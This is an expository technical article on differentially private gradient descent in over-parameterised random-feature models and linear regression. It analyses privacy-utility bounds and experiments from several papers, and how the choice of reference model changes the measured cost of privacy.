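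For the average path, the proof relies mainly on the fact that removing one sample moves θ* by only order 1/√p, up to logarithms. The parameters therefore depend so little on any one sample that the prediction for that sample behaves almost like a prediction for a new input, which is unlikely to be extreme. For the noise, the proof compares the fluctuations with those of a process without the gradient, which is ordinary Brownian motion. The gradient only pulls the parameters back, so removing it makes the fluctuations larger. Well-known bounds on the maximum of Brownian motion therefore also bound the original fluctuations.

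A clipping constant this large makes the proof easier but increases the added noise, which is proportional to C. *High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates* explains that choosing C so that clipping almost never happens adds noise and therefore introduces extra logarithmic factors in the bounds. It also cites experiments in which the lowest error occurred with significant clipping. The theorem's choice of C is therefore sufficient for a small gap but not necessarily the best.

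**Noise.** With clipping out of the way, the private parameters are the gradient-flow parameters at the stopping time plus Gaussian noise with mean zero. Inserting the prescribed values of T, C and σ gives the mean square of the noise in a new prediction. It is of order

d² / (n²ε²),

up to logarithms, and p has cancelled as described above.

Early stopping accounts for the remaining difference, which is between gradient flow at the stopping time and its limit θ*. The proof uses the gap between the d largest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix K and the rest. The d largest are of order pn/d and correspond to the linear part of the predictor. The other n − d are of order p, so gradient flow converges more slowly along their eigenvectors, by a factor of about n/d.

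With d = 3,000, n = 50,000 and all constants set to 1, gradient flow stopped at t = 3d/p has covered 99.8% of the distance to θ* in the d fast directions, but only 30% in the others. The gap widens as n/d grows, until the private run has learned nearly all of the linear part and very little of the rest.

The unfinished part hardly matters for new inputs. In those directions θ* mostly adds the narrow spikes that make it fit individual training labels. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the mean squared difference between the two predictions on a new input is of order

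d/n + n/d^1.5,

again up to logarithms. The early-stopped model and θ* therefore treat new people almost alike but training samples very differently.

**From predictions to losses.** Let u be the error of θ* on a new input and w the difference between the private prediction and that of θ*. The private loss minus the reference loss is the average of

(u + w)² − u² = 2uw + w².

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average of 2uw is at most twice the product of the root mean squares of u and w. The error u is of constant order because θ* does not generally predict perfectly. The gap in loss is therefore bounded by the root mean square of w rather than its square, so the theorem contains d/(nε), √(d/n) and √(n/d^1.5), although the squared differences are much smaller.

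The square root overestimates the noise's average effect on the loss. The noise has mean zero and does not depend on the new input, so its contribution to 2uw averages to zero over repeated private runs. As long as no gradient reaches the clipping threshold, the noise raises the average loss by order d²/(n²ε²). With the same numbers and ε = 1, that is 0.004 instead of 0.06. The loss in a single run can be higher or lower than the average.

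### How strong the bound is at realistic sizes

Bombari and Mondelli give the labelled image data sets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as examples of data with n between d and d^1.5. The table shows the three terms, without constants or logarithms, for these two and for the data sets from their experiments. The sizes of the image data sets other than MNIST are rounded, and ε is 1 except in the synthetic experiment, where it is 4.

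| Data | d | n | d/(nε) | √(d/n) | √(n/d^1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,000 | 50,000 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet | 90,000 | 1,300,000 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Synthetic | 100 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 1.41 |
| MNIST | 784 | 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 1.51 |

For CIFAR-10 the three terms add up to about 0.86, and the privacy term is the smallest. With labels of ±1, predicting zero gives a loss of 1, so a gap of 0.86 would be compatible with a private model that had learned almost nothing.

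More samples would not fix this, because as n grows, √(d/n) falls but √(n/d^1.5) rises. Their sum is smallest at n = d^1.25, where it equals 2/d^0.125. For d = 3,000, this minimum is 0.74. Reducing it to 0.2 would require 100 million dimensions and 10 billion samples.

For CIFAR-10 with δ = 1/n, the logarithmic factor log⁵n √log(1/δ) multiplies the first term by almost half a million, raising it to about 29,000. The theorem also requires n to be well above d log²d and well below d^1.5/log³d. With natural logarithms and constants of 1, no n satisfies both conditions for any d from 4 to 10¹⁵.

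The result also requires the number of parameters p to be at least n², which is 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10 and 1.7 trillion for ImageNet. Bombari and Mondelli attribute this condition, and the condition n ≪ d^1.5, to difficulties in analysing clipping. They expect the result to hold whenever p is much larger than n, but this remains unproved.

The theorem proves that the error added by privacy need not grow with p, and its formulas indicate how training time and clipping should scale. The evidence for the size of the gap on any actual data set is experimental.

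### Experiments with random features

The synthetic experiment used 2,000 standard Gaussian inputs in 100 dimensions. Each label was the sign of uᵀx for a fixed random direction u. Bombari and Mondelli trained with a hyperbolic tangent activation, ε = 4 and δ = 1/n, and chose the hyper-parameters with the best validation performance.

The test loss of θ* had the usual double-descent peak at p = n, while the test loss of DP-GD fell steadily as p grew and then levelled off close to that of θ*. Bombari and Mondelli compare the missing peak in DP-GD to the effect of a ridge penalty, which early stopping resembles.

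The experiment is outside the theorem's range. It used 2,000 samples with d = 100, which is twice d^1.5 = 1,000. The theorem also requires on the order of 4 million features, while the hyper-parameter search described below used 40,000. The private model still came close to θ*, which supports the authors' view that their conditions are stricter than necessary.

In a further test, with C fixed at 0.5√p, the best number of training steps decreased as p grew. When test loss was plotted against ηTp/d instead of T, the curves for different p coincided. The theorem gives the same scaling, up to logarithmic factors. A developer who widens a random-feature model but keeps the old number of steps would therefore train for too long and add unnecessary noise.

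With p fixed at 40,000, the authors then varied C and T together:

| Clipping constant C | Steps T | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Many | High loss, because the noise dominates |
| Small | Few | Loss close to 1, as at the start of training |
| Much larger than √p | Few | Poor, because the noise is too large for the actual gradients |
| About √p | ηT about d/p | Low loss |
| Small | Many | Low loss |

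In the worst settings the loss exceeded 1.6, so the model was much less accurate than one that always predicts zero.

The proof does not cover the last row, because it requires C to be large enough that clipping never happens, but the row's low loss is still easy to explain. The random displacement of the parameters depends on the product of C and the training time T, so halving C and doubling T leaves it unchanged. If C is so small that every gradient has length C after clipping, the distance the parameters can travel depends on the same product, so a smaller C only slows training. Clipping also does not change the limit when the model can fit every label, so it adds little bias.

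The (ε, δ) guarantee applies to one run with settings fixed in advance. A developer who tries many combinations of settings on the private data and keeps the best would need to account separately for the privacy loss from the additional runs.

### Experiments with a fully trained network

Bombari and Mondelli also trained two-layer ReLU networks on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They used DP-GD to train both layers with the cross-entropy loss, the multi-class version of the logistic loss. The theorem doesn't cover training both layers or using this loss, and the number of training images, 50,000, exceeds d^1.5.

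With all 50,000 images, test accuracy rose with network width and then levelled off, without falling as the network became over-parameterised. In networks with 1,000 hidden units (roughly a million parameters), the accuracy gap between DP-GD and ordinary gradient descent narrowed as the number of training images grew. A search over C and T at ε = 1 and δ = 1/n gave a pattern similar to the one for random features.

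These results suggest that over-parameterisation can also be harmless when the first layer is trained. They do not test the comparison with θ*, because gradient flow generally has no finite limit here, as with the logistic loss. The non-private baseline is instead a network trained for a finite time. MNIST is also easy enough that simple models do well on it.

### Where the free privacy comes from

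Bombari and Mondelli attribute the result to the surplus of samples on the linear plateau. On the order of d samples are enough for θ* to reach that plateau, and the rest mainly reduce the noise required for privacy.

With d = 3,000 and ε = 1, increasing the number of samples from 10,000 to 50,000 reduces d/(nε) from 0.3 to 0.06, while the reference barely changes. Privacy here doesn't reduce accuracy relative to θ* trained on the same data, but a non-private developer could have reached almost the same accuracy with far fewer samples.

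The same reasoning suggests that DP-GD would also match the error of θ* on later plateaus, where n lies between higher powers of d. Bombari and Mondelli expect this but have not proved it. Near the end of a plateau, as n approaches the next power of d, the error of θ* drops sharply. It is unclear whether the private model's error drops as fast, so privacy could noticeably increase error there even in a very wide model.

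### Small gaps and poor references

The theorem requires the labels to be bounded but places no condition on how they depend on the inputs. If the labels were coin flips, the private model and θ* would still have nearly the same expected loss, but neither could predict new labels better than chance.

The same can happen with labels that follow an exact rule without a linear part, such as the sign of x₁x₂ when the inputs point in uniformly random directions. On the linear plateau, both models then have nearly the same loss as a model that always predicts zero.

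In the synthetic experiment, where the label is the sign of uᵀx, the best linear predictor has a squared loss of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. With 2,000 samples in 100 dimensions, random features learn essentially only the linear part, so both θ* and the private model should stay near or above that value. Their classification accuracy could still be high, because the best linear predictor has the correct sign for every input. Whether a loss of 0.36 is good therefore depends on the model's use and can't be judged from the gap between the losses of θ* and the private model.

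At p = n, where θ* performs worst, the gap is misleading in the opposite direction. The absolute difference is large only because the private model predicts better than θ*. Most of that advantage comes from early stopping, which a non-private developer could also use without adding noise.

Noise can also help in networks that learn their features. Shi and colleagues construct a classification task in which each input has two parts. One contains a fixed signal vector multiplied by the label, and the other contains random noise perpendicular to the signal. They train a small convolutional network from a random initialisation with the logistic loss. The network applies the same filters to both parts.

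When the signal is weak enough relative to the noise, ordinary gradient descent drives the training loss as low as desired by memorising the noise in each training input, but it hardly learns the signal. The expected loss on new data stays at or above 0.1 throughout the training period the theorem covers. Under a further condition on the starting weights, the trained model misclassifies at least 11% of new inputs. If the signal is not too weak, gradient descent with added Gaussian noise and early stopping can achieve both low test error and a privacy guarantee.

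Shi and colleagues chose the task to show that a private model can outperform its non-private reference. This requires a signal strength within a particular range, since both methods do well above it and fail below it. Their algorithm differs from Bombari and Mondelli's DP-GD because it adds noise to the gradients without clipping them. The non-private reference has near-zero training loss on this task but misses the signal, so a private model that only matched it would also perform poorly.

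## Other noisy training methods and other reference points

Bombari and Mondelli add noise at every step of gradient descent and compare the result with the gradient-flow limit θ*. Other researchers add noise only once, to the finished solution, or reduce it as training proceeds. Some compare the private model with the true coefficients instead of θ*. Several of these methods have a weaker privacy guarantee than (ε, δ)-differential privacy, or none, so their accuracy is not directly comparable with that of DP-GD.

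### Adding noise once, to the finished interpolator

One way to make θ* private is to compute it as usual and then add Gaussian noise to every parameter before publishing it. Researchers call this output perturbation. The noise has to cover the sensitivity Δ, the largest distance by which replacing one record can move the solution. For ε below 1, it is enough to give the noise in each parameter a variance of

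2 ln(1.25/δ) Δ² / ε².

Liao and colleagues do this with random Fourier features, which are waves with random frequencies. Each feature has size 1 at every input, so the feature vectors have length √p. They bound the sensitivity by the sum of the two solutions' lengths, using the triangle inequality. Each solution has length at most ‖Y‖/√λ_min, and they assume that the whole label vector Y has length at most 1. They also show that λ_min is close to p if the random frequencies are high enough and p is at least of order n log n. The sensitivity is then at most about 2/√p, so a wider model needs less noise in each parameter.

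However, λ_min is close to p only with high probability over random data. The bound therefore does not cover the nearly identical samples that can move θ* arbitrarily far, so it does not establish differential privacy. A simple fix would be to shorten any solution longer than a preset length R to length R before adding the noise. Any two solutions would then be at most 2R apart, whatever the data.

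The noise is also large compared with the labels. The noise in a new prediction is the sum of p terms, each with a variance of about 8 ln(1.25/δ)/(pε²), so p cancels and the total variance is about 8 ln(1.25/δ)/ε². With δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε close to 1, the standard deviation is about 9.7. If 1,000 labels form a vector of length 1, a typical label has size 0.03, about 300 times smaller than the noise. Rescaling the labels does not help, because the sensitivity changes by the same factor.

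Adding the two lengths does not account for how close the solutions for neighbouring data sets usually are. Changing one sample typically moves θ* by at most about 1/√n of the length of θ*, so a method that could rely on typical shifts would need about √n times less noise. Even then, the noise in a prediction would be roughly the size of a label divided by ε. More data would not reduce this noise, because an interpolator fits every label exactly, however many samples there are. DP-GD stops before it fits individual labels exactly, and its noise in a prediction is only of order d/(nε). Early stopping is therefore a large part of why private training can come close to θ*.

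For noiseless labels, Liao and colleagues bound the error on new data in two parts. Their bound on the error of θ* falls no faster than n^(−1/4). Their bound on the distance between the private and non-private predictions is of order √p/(n^(1/4)ε), which grows with n because p must exceed n. The condition on the frequencies also makes θ* a weaker reference. It brings λ_min close to p by making the feature vectors of different inputs almost perpendicular. A new input's features are also almost perpendicular to the training features, so θ* predicts nearly zero for it.

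The experimental results look much better than this theory. On a data set of medical costs, with labels scaled between 0 and 1, the test error fell from 0.39 with 2,000 features to 0.11 with 10,000, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The method also beat two earlier ones: a version of output perturbation that guarantees δ = 0 and a private form of SGD on random features.

These errors are hard to reconcile with the algorithm, since the noise alone should add at least 94 to the squared error at any p. A mismatch of scale could explain the discrepancy. The paper defines a feature map that divides each feature by √p, but its sensitivity formula is for undivided features. Dividing the features makes the coefficients √p times larger, so the noise has to grow by the same factor. If the experiments omitted that increase, the models were much less private than ε = 1 suggests.

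Random Fourier features spread the error from the noise evenly across inputs. The noise increases the expected squared error at an input in proportion to the squared length of its feature vector, and all Fourier feature vectors have the same length. In ordinary linear regression, by contrast, the increase is larger for people with unusually large measurements. When Liao and colleagues split the medical data by sex and by smoking, the added training loss was similar across the groups.

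### Noise that fades as the model fits the data

In *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD*, Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus (2024) remove the clipping from DP-SGD to study the effect of noise alone. They make the noise shrink in proportion to the size of the training errors, because constant noise would keep accumulating in the unseen directions.

In the earlier three-parameter example, constant noise gives the unseen parameter θ₃ a variance of s²t, which reaches 20s² by t = 20. If the variance added per unit of time is instead s² times the training loss, and the noise is too weak to change the loss much, the variance of θ₃ levels off at 0.5s². This is because the loss under gradient flow is ½(9e⁻¹⁸ᵗ + e⁻²ᵗ), which integrates to 0.5 from t = 0 to infinity.

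Their general result compares two runs that use the same random batches, only one of which has the added noise. If the step size η is small enough, the expected squared distance between the runs at time t is at most

η p σ² ∫₀ᵗ L(θ(u)) du,

up to the scaling of the loss. Here σ sets the strength of the added noise and θ(u) is the noisy run. The gradient pulls the two runs together along the directions that the data determine, so only the added noise can drive them apart. Because this noise fades with the loss, the distance stays bounded if the loss falls fast enough. Ordinary SGD from zero converges to θ*, so the noisy run ends near θ*. The bound is proportional to p, though, so a wider model is sure to stay close only if σ or the accumulated loss is smaller.

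Fading noise gives no useful privacy guarantee, as Sander and colleagues acknowledge, because the noise is almost zero late in training but replacing one record still changes the limit. They suggest reducing the clipping constant in proportion to the noise. That would keep the privacy loss of each step constant, but the losses would still add up. A schedule based on the training errors would also reveal information about the data.

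In a diagonal linear network, noise changes which interpolator training prefers. Pesme and colleagues showed in 2021 that random batches already act like a smaller starting scale α, which favours sparse solutions. Sander and colleagues prove that the added noise multiplies the effective α by a further factor of

exp(−2ησ² ∫₀^∞ L du).

The noise also moves the transformed coefficients of the mirror flow along the unseen directions. The limit is therefore the one a noise-free flow would reach from a slightly different starting point. The smaller α favours sparsity, but the random shift can work against it.

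In a simulation with 40 samples and 100 coefficients, of which 5 were non-zero, the smaller α mattered more. The noisy run ended closer to the true coefficients than SGD, and SGD ended closer than gradient descent. But the noise in this analysis is proportional to each weight, so weights near zero receive hardly any. DP-GD adds the same amount of noise to every weight, including those that should stay near zero, so the result does not show that privacy noise promotes sparsity.

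Their ImageNet experiment uses constant noise to test how batch size affects accuracy. In DP-SGD, the noise in the average gradient is proportional to σ/B, where B is the batch size, so developers use very large batches to reduce it. But Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles found in 2023 that larger batches gave lower accuracy when σ/B and the number of steps stayed the same. The 2024 paper repeated the comparison without clipping, on a residual network with 25 million parameters trained for 72,000 steps. Small batches again did better, even though the added noise was larger than the gradient at B = 128.

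Clipping therefore cannot be the only cause, and Sander and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit bias of random batches. In linear and random-feature regression, the choice of batches does not affect the limit. But for networks that train all their layers, full-batch gradient flow may be a weaker reference than ordinary SGD, so a comparison with it could understate how much privacy reduces performance.

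### Linear regression judged against the true coefficients

*High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates* uses the true coefficients β as the reference. The labels are y = xᵀβ plus noise, the inputs are Gaussian, and there are many more samples than dimensions, so the model is not over-parameterised. The excess risk is half the average squared difference between the private predictions and those of β, so it cannot be negative.

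The paper measures privacy with zero-concentrated differential privacy, in which a single number ρ bounds how far the output distributions on two neighbouring data sets can diverge. A smaller ρ means stronger privacy. By the standard conversion, ρ = 0.1 guarantees ε ≈ 2.25 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

With γ = d/n, a one-pass version of DP-GD achieves an excess risk of order

γ + γ²/ρ².

No method with the same privacy guarantee can achieve a better rate for all β of length up to 1. Both results assume that the label noise has constant variance and that the inputs vary by comparable amounts in every direction. They apply to small γ after n and d have gone to infinity.

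The term γ is the usual error from estimating d coefficients from n samples, which is also present in non-private least squares. The term γ²/ρ² is the error added by privacy. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 samples, γ is 0.01. Ignoring constants, privacy adds 0.0001 at ρ = 1, 0.01 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.04 at ρ = 0.05. The privacy term is larger than γ only when ρ is below √γ.

The privacy term matches the mean squared noise in Bombari and Mondelli's random-feature predictions, d²/(n²ε²), apart from logarithms and the different privacy measure. In both formulas d is the input dimension, so privacy adds about as much error to a random-feature model with millions of parameters as to linear regression on the original inputs.

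The proof of the lower bound uses a hypothetical attack that computes

(y − xᵀβ) · xᵀ(θ − β)

for each training sample. This is the sample's label noise multiplied by the model's error on that input. It averages zero for samples the model has not seen, but it tends to be positive for training samples, because the model has moved slightly towards their noise. The paper shows that, for a suitable random choice of β, these values must add up to at least order d. Privacy limits each sample's average to about ρ times the square root of the excess risk. The n averages can therefore reach a total of d only if the excess risk is at least of order d²/(n²ρ²).

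The algorithm uses each sample in only one step, so replacing a record changes that step by at most twice the step size times the clipping constant C. A cap on the step size prevents later steps from enlarging the difference. This bound holds for every data set, unlike the one Liao and colleagues derive from λ_min.

Since the developer publishes only the final parameters, noise added in later steps also protects earlier records. If the step size is constant, it is best to add all the noise at the end, which is output perturbation again. The excess risk is then of order γ log(1/γ) + γ² log²(1/γ)/ρ². Spreading the noise over the run while the step size decreases lowers the powers of the logarithms, and a schedule roughly proportional to 1/t removes them. Output perturbation is therefore almost optimal for this algorithm, although it works badly for the interpolator. In simulations, it beat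 some of the decreasing schedules when n was small relative to d.

The paper also explains why strong clipping helps. It sets C = c√d, where √d is the order of a typical gradient. Raising c well above 1 multiplies the privacy term by about c², because the noise grows with c while the gradients, no longer clipped, do not. Lowering c below 1 does not worsen the rate if the step size increases to compensate. The clipped gradients still point in the right direction on average because the errors are Gaussian and therefore symmetric. In the earlier example with labels 0, 0 and 3, the errors were lopsided, so clipping moved the minimum.

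In experiments on synthetic data, images of the digits 1 and 7, and Californian house prices, the loss rose once c exceeded 1. For the real data, the means and standard deviations used for normalisation were computed without privacy protection, and the house-price results exclude a few unstable runs.

Privacy adds more error when many input directions have little variance. Suppose the density of the variances is proportional to 1/√λ near zero, and β has components of similar size in all directions. For the paper's algorithm with rapidly decreasing steps, privacy then becomes the larger source of error at ρ of order γ^(1/3) instead of γ^(1/2). With γ = 0.001 and constants ignored, that is 0.1 instead of 0.03. The model learns about the weak directions mainly from rare samples with unusually large components along them, and differential privacy limits how much each sample can influence the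 model.

### A diffusion model of noisy SGD

Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, track the risk of noisy SGD over a single pass through the data, with n and d of similar size. They leave out clipping and replace the discrete steps with a diffusion, a continuous random process similar to the one Bombari and Mondelli use. They prove that, when d is large, the diffusion and noisy SGD have nearly the same risk throughout training. The expected loss is the loss of gradient flow plus an increase from the random order of samples and another from the privacy noise.

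A simple case shows how large these parts can be. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the label noise has variance ζ², the step size is h/d, and the algorithm adds noise of variance σ² to each entry of the gradient. Without a ridge penalty, their equations imply that the mean squared error on new data levels off at

(ζ² + hσ²/2) / (1 − h/2).

With ζ² = 0.2 and h = 0.5, gradient flow reaches an error of 0.20 and SGD without privacy noise reaches 0.27. Adding noise with σ = 1 raises the error to 0.60.

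Gradient flow here follows the slope of the expected loss over the whole distribution, not the training loss. Without a penalty, it converges to β instead of θ*. Two papers can therefore compare private training with "gradient flow" but use different references.

Lin and colleagues also calculate privacy for the diffusion, not for SGD. They conjecture that the two processes have the same distribution in high dimensions and support this with simulations, but prove only that the risks agree. *High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates* likewise notes that privacy for the diffusion differs from a guarantee on the algorithm. In an experiment with 1,000 dimensions and 1,500 samples, the estimated privacy loss without clipping was lower than a published bound for clipped training at similar risk. However, the estimate covered only selected pairs of records from the data set,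 while the bound holds for every possible pair.

### A network that learns more with noise than without

In a network that learns its features, added noise can lower the test error, as in the classification task of Shi and colleagues, where each input pairs a signal vector μ, multiplied by the label, with a perpendicular noise vector. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, the difficulty of the task depends on the signal-to-noise ratio

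SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d),

which compares the length of the signal with the typical length of the noise.

The result depends on the shape of the activation function, which is proportional to z^q, with q at least 3, for small positive inputs z and linear with slope 1 beyond a small threshold κ. A filter (a set of weights that the network applies to both vectors) therefore learns very slowly while its response is weak.

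Under ordinary gradient descent, the filters' responses to the noise in individual training inputs cross the threshold κ first, because the noise vectors are much longer than the signal vector μ. The network then memorises the noise instead of learning the signal. In DP-GD, the accumulated random noise also pushes some filters' responses to μ past κ, after which they grow quickly. If DP-GD stops at the right time, the network misclassifies at most 1% of new inputs.

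Gradient descent fails if 1/SNR is at least of order n^(1/q), up to logarithms. DP-GD succeeds if 1/SNR is below a small constant times both √n and √d/m², where m is the number of filters for each class. The dimension also must be much larger than n², and at least of order n⁴ when q = 3. Shi and colleagues state the conditions on the threshold, step size and starting weights separately for each method, so the comparison applies only to problems that meet both sets of conditions.

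The paper's simulations used 1,000 samples, 2,000 dimensions and a signal of length 1. At σ = 0.1, both methods classified almost all new inputs correctly. At σ = 0.5, DP-GD was 95% accurate and gradient descent was 75% accurate. But the paper's privacy formula gives weak guarantees for these settings. At σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives ε ≈ 10 after ten steps and ε ≈ 236 after 1,000 steps, a number of steps on the order of the theorem's stopping time. The simulations show that noise can improve accuracy, but they don't show that it does so when it is strong enough to give meaningful privacy.

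A developer without privacy requirements could add the same noise, so gradient descent with a tuned amount of noise would be a stronger reference here. Shi and colleagues also cite a less favourable analysis by Ding and colleagues (2025), in which private training needs a higher signal-to-noise ratio than non-private training. In that analysis, a network that memorises noise when trained non-privately often also does so when trained privately.

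### What each reference measures

To illustrate how much the choice of reference matters, suppose a private random-feature model has an expected squared loss of 0.30 on new data, where always predicting zero would give 1.

| Reference | Loss of the reference | Excess loss of the private model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-flow limit θ* | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Tuned early-stopped or ridge solution | 0.24 | 0.06 |
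| Best predictor with the same features | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| True rule behind the labels | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The private model does only 0.01 worse than θ*, but this gap doesn't isolate the harm done by the privacy noise. θ* itself does 0.05 worse than the tuned solution because it fits noise in the labels, and the private model offsets some of the harm from privacy noise by stopping early and avoiding part of that loss. Comparing with θ* still suits Bombari and Mondelli's question of whether clipping, noise and a limited training time must do more damage as p grows, and it needs no assumption about the rule behind the labels.

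An organisation deciding whether to adopt private training would learn more by comparing it with the tuned solution, because that is what it could otherwise deploy. The gap is then 0.06, six times as large. This reference is harder to define because it depends on the validation data and on how many settings the developer tries.

Finding the best predictor with the same features requires full knowledge of the distribution, so outside simulations it can usually be used only in theory. Of the 0.10 excess over this predictor, 0.04 is also present in the tuned non-private solution, mainly because the data are limited. Collecting more samples could reduce both this 0.04 and the remaining 0.06.

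The true rule has a loss of 0.10 because of noise in the new labels. The best predictor's loss is 0.10 higher because the features cannot fully represent the true rule, and neither more data nor weaker privacy would remove that difference. In linear regression with labels generated by β, the two references are the same because the true coefficients are also the best ones.

A reference that no method can beat also makes it possible to prove lower bounds. The rate γ + γ²/ρ² is a lower bound for every private method because the excess over β cannot be negative. There is no such bound on the excess over θ*, which can be negative.
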